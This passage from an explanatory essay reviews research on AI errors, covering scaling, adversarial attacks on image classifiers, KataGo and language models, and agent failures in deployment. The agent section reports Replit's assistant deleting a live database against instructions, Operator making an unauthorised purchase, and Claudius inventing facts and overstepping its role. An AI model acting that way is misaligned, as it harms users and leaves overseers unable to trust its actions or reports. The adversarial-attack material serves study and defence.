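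Relative increases are also misleading for weak models, which have little room to get worse. Chakrabarti reports that the decline within an answer grows up to 39 times with scale. The figure apparently comes from comparing the 32-billion-parameter model with the 1.7-billion one on a test called FActScore. At the start of its answers, 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported, so the largest possible relative increase was about 11%.

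The same problem affects his evidence that errors cause further errors. The smallest Qwen3 model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. But the larger model made unsupported claims less often in both cases. After a supported claim, its rate was 29%, compared with 74% for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the ratios imply that its rate was about 50%, compared with about 80% for the smallest model.

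Chakrabarti also splits error in a way that resembles Hägele and colleagues' method. At each step he compares the probability that a model gives a token with the probability from a stronger model. If δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, then

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

He calls the variance "risk". Its share of the total rose from 31% to 49% between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, but only because the variance shrank more slowly than the average disagreement. The larger share therefore isn't evidence that risk increased.

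His best evidence comes from an experiment in which he lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models, which suggests that poor word choices early on lead to later errors, much as Jo suspected in the car wash experiments. But the method needs a stronger model at every step, so some of the benefit may come from that model's knowledge.

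Few of these errors are silly, because an ordinary reader wouldn't notice a false detail in a stranger's biography. The study is more relevant to how errors spread than to whether scaling removes obvious ones.

### Do larger models talk themselves out of the right answer?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for problems on which small models beat large ones. He tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored those with around 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Larger models did better on 715 problems (48.1%).

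Hakim attributes the large models' lower accuracy on the 115 problems to long-winded answers. The large models wrote about 59% more than the small ones. When he told a group of models to answer briefly, the large ones' accuracy rose from about 40% to 67% and the small ones' fell from 84% to 81%, which cut the gap by two thirds. He concludes that large models have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

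The way Hakim chose the 115 problems makes this hard to judge. If four large models and many small ones each had an independent 80% chance of solving any given problem, at least two of the large models would fail by chance on about 18% of problems. On those problems, the large models' success rate would be roughly 30 points or more below the small models'. Many of the 115 may be problems that the large models failed by chance.

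If so, almost any new prompt would have helped the large models, for the same reason that old failures often pass on a retest, while the small models, having been lucky, would have done slightly worse. The results matched this pattern. Hakim set the models to choose the most probable token each time, so repeating the old prompt wouldn't show this effect, but changing the wording could. A fair comparison would include another new prompt that didn't ask for brevity.

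He also tried the short-answer prompts only on the 115 problems. The same prompts might have lowered the large models' scores on some of the other 1,370, which include many where large models had been ahead.

Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. On BoolQ, a reading test, asking for brevity didn't reduce the gap at all, which would be surprising if the large models had just been unlucky there. Hakim suggests the large models need the extra words to connect different parts of a passage. But his most striking results, in which the large models overtook the small ones on two tests, depend on only 13 problems from one test and 11 from the other.

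Two of the four "large" models in the experiment also had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and one had only 32 billion. The study is a good reason to try asking for shorter answers, but it is weak evidence that large models are worse at some easy problems or that wordiness is the cause.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

Reasoning for longer can also introduce silly errors, though it is different from scaling up a model's size. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when this happens. In the simplest one, the model is given two items, such as an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many items there are, which is always two.

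With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code. In the reasoning the researchers read, models sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details. They tended to try to use everything in the prompt, including the irrelevant parts.

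OpenAI's o3 was less easily distracted, but it had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one example, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of *n* people share a birthday, and the task is to give the number of rooms, which is one. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and started calculating. Adding more irrelevant material helped o3, apparently because it disguised the puzzle.

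The researchers asked each model for different amounts of reasoning. They also let each model answer five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. In the second test, DeepSeek's R1 had the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but it had no such drop when the researchers asked for more reasoning. R1's long reasoning may therefore have been a symptom of confusion. The evidence that long reasoning hurts accuracy is stronger for Opus 4, which got worse in both tests.

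Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail, so they don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. Models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer on four existing sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant details. Longer reasoning also did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. It improved the results of much newer models on Humanity's First Exam, especially for text.

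### The results side by side

| Study | Sizes compared | Measure | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 13 million to 280 billion parameters in the main families | Performance on 11 tasks chosen for inverse scaling | Mostly worse |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 to 540 billion | The same 11 tasks | Worse, then better on six; worse on four; better on one |
| Zhou and colleagues | 350 million to 176 billion, plus models of undisclosed size | Correct, wrong and avoidant responses | More correct and more wrong answers, less avoidance |
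| Hägele and colleagues | Up to 32 billion | Accuracy, and the inconsistent share of errors | Better accuracy; inconsistent share lower on easy questions, with a noisy rise on the hardest |
| Chakrabarti | 0.6 to 32 billion | Unsupported claims in long answers | Generally fewer, but a larger relative increase within an answer |
| Hakim | 0.5 to 405 billion | Accuracy on each of 1,485 problems | Better on 48.1%, worse on 7.7% |
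| Gema and colleagues | None; reasoning length varied instead | Accuracy on simple counting with distractions | With longer reasoning, worse for Claude Opus 4 and mixed for other models |

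## Deliberate searches for inputs that break strong systems

Comparisons of small and large models mostly measure each model's average error rate on a fixed set of questions. But someone who wants a system to fail needs only one input that makes it fail. An adversarial input is one that someone found by deliberately searching for a failure.

Any question or picture has an enormous number of slight variants. If a searcher tries 10,000 of them at random, we can calculate her chance of finding at least one failure in the same way as for the earlier pool of a million easy questions.

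| Share of variants that fail | Chance of failure for a user who tries one | Chance of success for a searcher who tries 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 10% |

When a system's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, an ordinary user encounters failures a hundredth as often, but someone who tries 10,000 random variants of an input still has a 63% chance of finding one that fails. A further tenfold fall lowers that chance to about 10%, but trying 100,000 variants raises it back to 63%. Real searches are also much more efficient than random ones, because they use the result of each attempt to choose the next.

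### Altered pictures

Adversarial inputs first attracted attention in image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes networks that did well on new photographs but misclassified altered copies that looked the same as the originals. It suggests that such copies exist close to almost every picture in a test set, but are so improbable that they hardly ever appear in the set itself. If so, a test on ordinary pictures would miss almost all of them.

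Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are vulnerable to such inputs mainly because they behave in a largely linear way. For example, a classifier might add up the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour picture, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Randomly raising or lowering every number by 0.01 typically moves the total by about 4, because most of the changes cancel out. Choosing the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way moves it by 1,500, nearly 400 times as far, although the change to the picture is equally faint.

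The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that fool the network and trains it to answer them correctly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *f*(*x*) is the network's answer to input *x* and *y* is the right answer. Adversarial training instead minimises

average of max *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*),

where the maximum is over every change *t* that the developer wants the network to withstand. The difficulty is that the developer has to specify these changes in advance. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, quote the researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

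### The ring that KataGo couldn't see

Image classifiers might be easy to fool because they aren't good enough yet. Researchers can test this with the board game Go, since the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is probably superhuman above 128 visits.

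In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of the program. It could run the copy's network on any position but had no access to the parameters. It started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

The first opponent Wang and colleagues trained exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games. They then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, so they trained a new opponent.

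The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would avoid this mistake, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
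|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The extra search helped, but KataGo still lost most games with over 2,400 times as much of it. (Fifty games give only a rough estimate, and the true rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.)

The opponent beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. This is strong evidence that it wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

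People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then, without a computer's help, used the strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players reproduced the strategy against KataGo and four other strong programs.

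The trained opponent transferred much less well to other programs. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. A person who understood the idea could adapt it to each program.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but three years of ordinary play had apparently not exposed the weakness. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before.

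### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions in which the ring was already forming to start 0.08% of its practice games. By the following May, the old opponent won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

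*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a longer run of this defence and two other defences. New opponents beat all three.

A version of KataGo from May 2024 had more than twice as much training on known positions as the one from May 2023, but it still lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits to an opponent that used a larger ring. A version from December 2023 also had an unrelated weakness. It would give away two stones in a position where it then needed to take one back, but the recapture was illegal under a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with that rule.

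Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent won 42% of games against it when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separately trained opponent won 81% when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made KataGo harder to beat when it had time to search.

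KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the ring opponent.

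The last result makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

### Who pays more?

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Opponent's training compute as a share of KataGo's | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, unpatched | 4,096 | 14% | 97.3% |
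| December 2023, trained on known positions | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | under 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |

Finding an attack took much less compute than training KataGo, but still a lot. The 14% in the first row is about 2,200 days, or six years, of work for a single V100, a chip made for training AI systems. After that, reusing the strategy took almost no compute, and Pelrine needed only the game records.

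Defending against a known attack takes even less compute. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. But a defender has many attacks to cover. The different rings look much alike to a human player, who finds them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one carried over poorly to the next. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Their results date from 2024, and newer versions of KataGo may hold up better.

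### Distracting sentences added to sums

Someone trying to break a language model can enter any text, so they have far more options than a Go player choosing among a few hundred legal moves. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) automated a search for harmless-looking additions that make a model get a math problem wrong. GPT-4o proposed an addition, a second model answered the altered problem, and a third checked the answer. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times.

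The researchers were targeting DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but querying it thousands of times would have been slow and expensive, so they ran the search on the cheaper DeepSeek V3. They found additions that made V3 answer 574 of 1,618 problems incorrectly. R1 then got 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong.

Many of the 114 weren't real failures. When the researchers checked by hand, only about 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, or 3.4% of the starting problems.

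They then picked three pieces of text that could be added to any problem: some advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They report that the three together raised R1's error rate on 225 problems from 1.5% to 4.5%.

The threefold rise is probably misleading. The 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to an error, which appears to give R1 three chances to go wrong, while the 1.5% is for one chance. Three attempts without any added sentence would produce at least one error

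1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

of the time if the errors were independent. The same calculation for a smaller model trained on R1's answers gives about 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Chance alone could therefore explain both results.

The figures for single sentences are better evidence, but they show smaller effects. One sentence doubled R1's error rate, one multiplied it by 1.7 and one had no effect. According to the paper's abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but it was the sentence with no effect if the results list the sentences in the same order as the examples. With 225 problems, even doubling the error rate means only three or four extra mistakes.

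The most effective addition was the suggested answer, which isn't really irrelevant to the problem. R1 correctly answered 61 to one geometry problem. With an added question about whether the answer might be around 175, R1 ran into contradictions in its working and chose 175 because it was the suggested answer.

These effects are far smaller than the 32-point drop in GPT-4o's score when *GSM-Symbolic* added irrelevant clauses to the problems, perhaps because those clauses looked like part of the calculation.

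### Does size protect a model?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They had adapted the models to simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. In their main attack, they used the model's own parameters to find the ten tokens most likely to cause an error, then added them to the end of the text. The added text usually reads as gibberish, but a person can still see that the email is spam. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

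Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, it worked better against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say whether the first of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

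Accuracy on normal inputs was a poor guide to how well a model resisted attack. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested both classified 99.5% of normal emails correctly, yet larger models were no better at resisting the attack on that task. This fits the law of robustness, under which a network needs a minimum size to be smooth but isn't guaranteed to be smooth at that size.

Adversarial training worked much better than size alone. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. They also resisted the attack better when the extra tokens came near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model reliably resisted it when the tokens came at the beginning.

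Howe and colleagues also compared how the two sides' costs grow. If *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* is the compute an attacker needs to keep the same success rate, then roughly

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*,

with *s* below 1 for every model size they studied. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. But attacks also became more expensive relative to defence as models grew. If this continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage, though that is a long extrapolation from fairly small models.

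A growth rate doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute in total. In this experiment the attacker ran a new search for every email, while the defender trained once. In Go the attacker also trained once and could then reuse the strategy.

### Does more reasoning protect it?

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied inference compute using the company's o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models math problems, including simple sums, and instructed them to ignore an accompanying passage. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one.

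One attack filled the passage with worked examples that all gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. More reasoning also helped against an attacking program that could try up to 25 times and learn from its failures. OpenAI had not trained the models to resist these attacks.

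There were exceptions. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the pattern. An attacker who could directly adjust the numbers that represent the text inside the model could succeed nearly every time, although ordinary users can't do this. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

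The evidence from pictures is weaker. A version of o1 recognised altered photographs more accurately when it reasoned more, but it also did better on unaltered ones, so part of the gain may be better recognition in general. The alterations were designed to fool Google's Bard, an older chatbot. KataGo's defences worked well against old opponents but failed against new ones, so a search for alterations that fool o1 itself would be a harder test.

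*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, which would explain why it helps some models more than others. In the paper's experiments with models that handle pictures and text, step-by-step reasoning greatly improved robustness, but only in models that were already fairly robust. A developer might therefore get more robustness from inference compute by first doing a little adversarial training.

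People also run such searches to get chatbots past their safety rules, and developers have yet to find a reliable defence.

### People have blind spots too

One objection is that this standard is unfair, because people are exploitable too. If a single reliable way to cause a mistake proved that a system lacked understanding, people would also lack it. For example, nearly everyone sees two equal lines as unequal when one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Magicians and swindlers make a living from similar weaknesses.

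The comparison holds for the existence of blind spots, and it is a good reason not to demand perfection. Tseng and colleagues use a more reasonable standard, which they call human robustness. Under this standard, nobody should be able to make a Go program commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't, but KataGo fails to meet even that.

The comparison with human optical illusions is weaker when it comes to recovering from the error. Someone who knows about the line illusion still sees it, but can measure the lines and trust the ruler. A novice at Go can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, and can use the same defence when the ring has a different shape. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost to new variants.

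The comparison with people is also unequal because Wang and colleagues trained their opponent on about a million games against copies of KataGo that didn't learn from losing. Nobody can do this with a person, so we don't know how many strange weaknesses such a search would find in people. A program that kept learning during the attack would be a fairer comparison with a human, and Tseng and colleagues suggest continued learning as a possible defence.

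## Errors in everyday use and in agents at work

Most people use AI systems to get an answer or finish a job, and more and more of them use agents, systems in which a language model takes actions such as sending emails, editing files or placing orders. In real use, unlike in most laboratory tests, the tasks matter to somebody, a run may last for weeks, and mistakes have consequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

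Reports of such errors rarely include a count of successes. We can't work out an error rate from Operator's one unauthorised purchase without knowing how many purchases it made correctly. American aviation regulators, by contrast, can check their target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours because airlines record the hours they fly.

Reports also often leave out which model made the mistake. This matters because users of free and paid products are judging different systems, as Karpathy pointed out. According to The Decoder, he considers the free ones outdated.

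Suppose a company's free product answers 90% of all questions and makes silly errors on 3% of them, while its paid product answers the other 10% and makes silly errors on 0.3%. About 99% of the silly errors then come from the free product, so we could learn almost nothing about the paid one from a collection of screenshots.

### A café without a stove

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were going off too quickly. The baristas began displaying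 its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

These errors resemble the car wash answers. Cafés normally buy eggs, and canned tomatoes keep longer, but neither purchase suited this café. Whoever briefed Mona may be partly to blame for the eggs. A human manager would notice the missing stove on walking into the kitchen, but Mona may have had no way to know about it unless somebody told it. The tomatoes are harder to excuse, because Mona ordered them specifically for fresh sandwiches.

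Andon Labs had already opened a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist (2026) reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000 and got the shop ready for opening day, but failed to schedule any staff. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* adds that Luna ordered too many toilet seat covers and set up no window displays.

Setting up a shop takes many decisions, and Luna must have got most of them right for the shop to open at all. But nobody collects examples of sensible orders, so we can't tell whether these agents made one silly purchase in ten or one in a thousand.

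### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* provides a longer record. It describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it lost money.

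Claudius also made mistakes without being tricked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

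Anthropic later gave the job to newer models and let them run more machines, including one in New York and one in London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The remaining errors were often of a familiar kind:

| Kind of error | First phase (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Second phase (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost | Mostly profitable, but sold its own branded hats very cheaply |
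| Giving in to customers | Handed out discount codes and free items | Gave fewer discounts but more refunds and store credit |
| False information | Invented a payment account and an Andon Labs employee called Sarah | Believed one person's unsupported claim about how a whole group of staff had voted |
| Exceeding its role | Promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer | Tried to hire an Anthropic employee as a security guard |

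The comparison doesn't show how much the newer models helped, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions too. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. In addition, staff had enjoyed talking Claudius into bad deals, but by the second phase they were getting tired of it.

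The second phase added a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Using copies of Astra to check one another has the same problem.

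Cash's arithmetic may not have been reliable either. In one message that Anthropic published, it gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25. The gap should be $12,350.80. The figures might come from different moments, but a reader couldn't tell that from the message.

Not every failure in the second phase was silly. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a colleague told them about the Onion Futures Act, a little-known 1958 American law that bans such deals. The response to shoplifting was much sillier. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were.

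Project Vend also showed that an agent can abandon a correction during a long run. In the first phase, an employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It relied on written notes because its full history was too long for the model to process at once. An agent that works for weeks has to record a correction and use it later, whereas a chatbot usually only has to apply it for the rest of a conversation.

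On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah, who didn't exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it said it would make deliveries itself, wearing a blazer. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. A test using short, separate questions would probably not have revealed this behavior.

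### Why long tasks go wrong

An agent must get many steps right to finish a long task. If it has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and concluded that failures compound as tasks get longer, and that agents often fail to complete a task even when they can do each part of it.

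TravelPlanner is a test in which an agent has to plan a multi-day trip that meets many conditions, such as a budget. GPT-4 often met individual conditions, but only 0.6% of its plans met all of them. A model could score this low without any special inability to combine skills. If a plan had ten independent conditions and the model met each one 60% of the time, it would meet all ten 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and adding programs that checked the plans raised the best result to about 65%.

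Albayaydh and colleagues also describe research in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking the user for them. Claudius's payment account may be an example. In a chat, the user can see and correct an invented detail, but an agent may act on it before anyone checks.

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability, which it calls a time horizon. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 80% therefore requires giving it tasks about eleven times shorter.

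The forum commenter tdko gives METR's earlier results for GPT-5:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

The 50% horizon more than doubled from one model to the other, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. A simple model helps to interpret this. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its probability of completing a task of length *t* is e^(−λ*t*) for some constant λ. The ratio of the two horizons is then

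ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1.

Both measured ratios are well above this, so a steady risk of failure per minute can't explain them. How long a task takes a person must therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is for the agent. The agent fails at some short tasks and completes some very long ones, as we would expect of a jagged system.

The estimates are rough, however. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR also gets the 50% and 80% horizons from a single smooth curve, so a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon a lot.

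The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5. The new estimates are about 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 3 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5, so Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. Stronger models have since replaced both, and the newer models' 80% horizons would be a better test of whether the gap persists.

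### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Two agents can have the same accuracy and still differ in how far people can depend on them. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it means | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way each time | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs |
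| Robustness | It copes with changed conditions | Divided accuracy after tool faults, new data formats or reworded instructions by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Its confidence matches its results | Had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Its failures do limited harm | Had another AI model look for broken rules and rate the damage |

Their overall score is the average of the first three. They report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster.

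Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA, a set of 165 tasks, requires an assistant to browse the web and work with files. The other set, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

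They conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rewording the instructions still lowered some agents' scores noticeably, although most handled technical faults well.

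Reliability does seem to have lagged behind accuracy, but the scores exaggerate the gap. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the agent that failed five tasks in six scored 0.69 for reliability, which left less room for improvement. A fairer comparison is how far the agents fall short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent failed 76% fewer tasks than the least accurate one, and its reliability score was 52% closer to perfect. More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92.

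The measure of consistency creates another difficulty. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that solves a task in all five attempts scores 1 for consistent outcomes, one that solves it four times scores 0.36, and one that solves it three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1. Its score therefore falls if it improves to solving the task four times in five, though any user would prefer the improved agent. On the tracker, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, and one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

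This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. That may be true too, but a small model that reliably fails would also be consistent.

Some earlier figures for consistency are too low. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about a draft of the study, reported scores of 30% to 75% for consistent outcomes. Readers then noticed that the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected scores range from 55% to 87%. The team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to and on websites, and closed these loopholes before the final version.

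Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have warned of the Replit, Operator and New York failures. That is plausible, but they matched each failure to a test after it had happened and didn't run the tests on those products.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also describe two ways their predictions could be wrong. The first is that reliability keeps rising in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in about three years. They think this is unlikely because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, as a power law implies. The second is that accuracy gets so high that the pattern of the remaining failures stops mattering. For agents working alone where mistakes are serious, they think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

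### Why unpredictable errors cost more

People can plan around a mistake they expect. Suppose someone has 1,000 tasks that would each take her 10 minutes by hand. Checking an agent's work takes 3 minutes per task, and an error she misses takes 200 minutes to repair.

The first agent fails on 100 tasks, all of them refunds, and does everything else correctly. Once she knows this, she handles the refunds herself, which takes 1,000 minutes. The second agent fails on only 20, but they could be any of the 1,000 tasks.

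| Agent and strategy | Errors made by the agent | Her time |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on every refund; she does the refunds herself | none, since it gets no refunds | 1,000 minutes |
| Fails on 2% at random; she checks nothing | 20 | 4,000 minutes |
| Fails on 2% at random; she checks everything and redoes the failures | 20 | 3,200 minutes |

The first agent fails on 10% of tasks in a known way, while the second fails on 2% but costs her at least three times as much. If she checked none of the second agent's work, its error rate would have to fall to 0.5% before it cost as little as the first.

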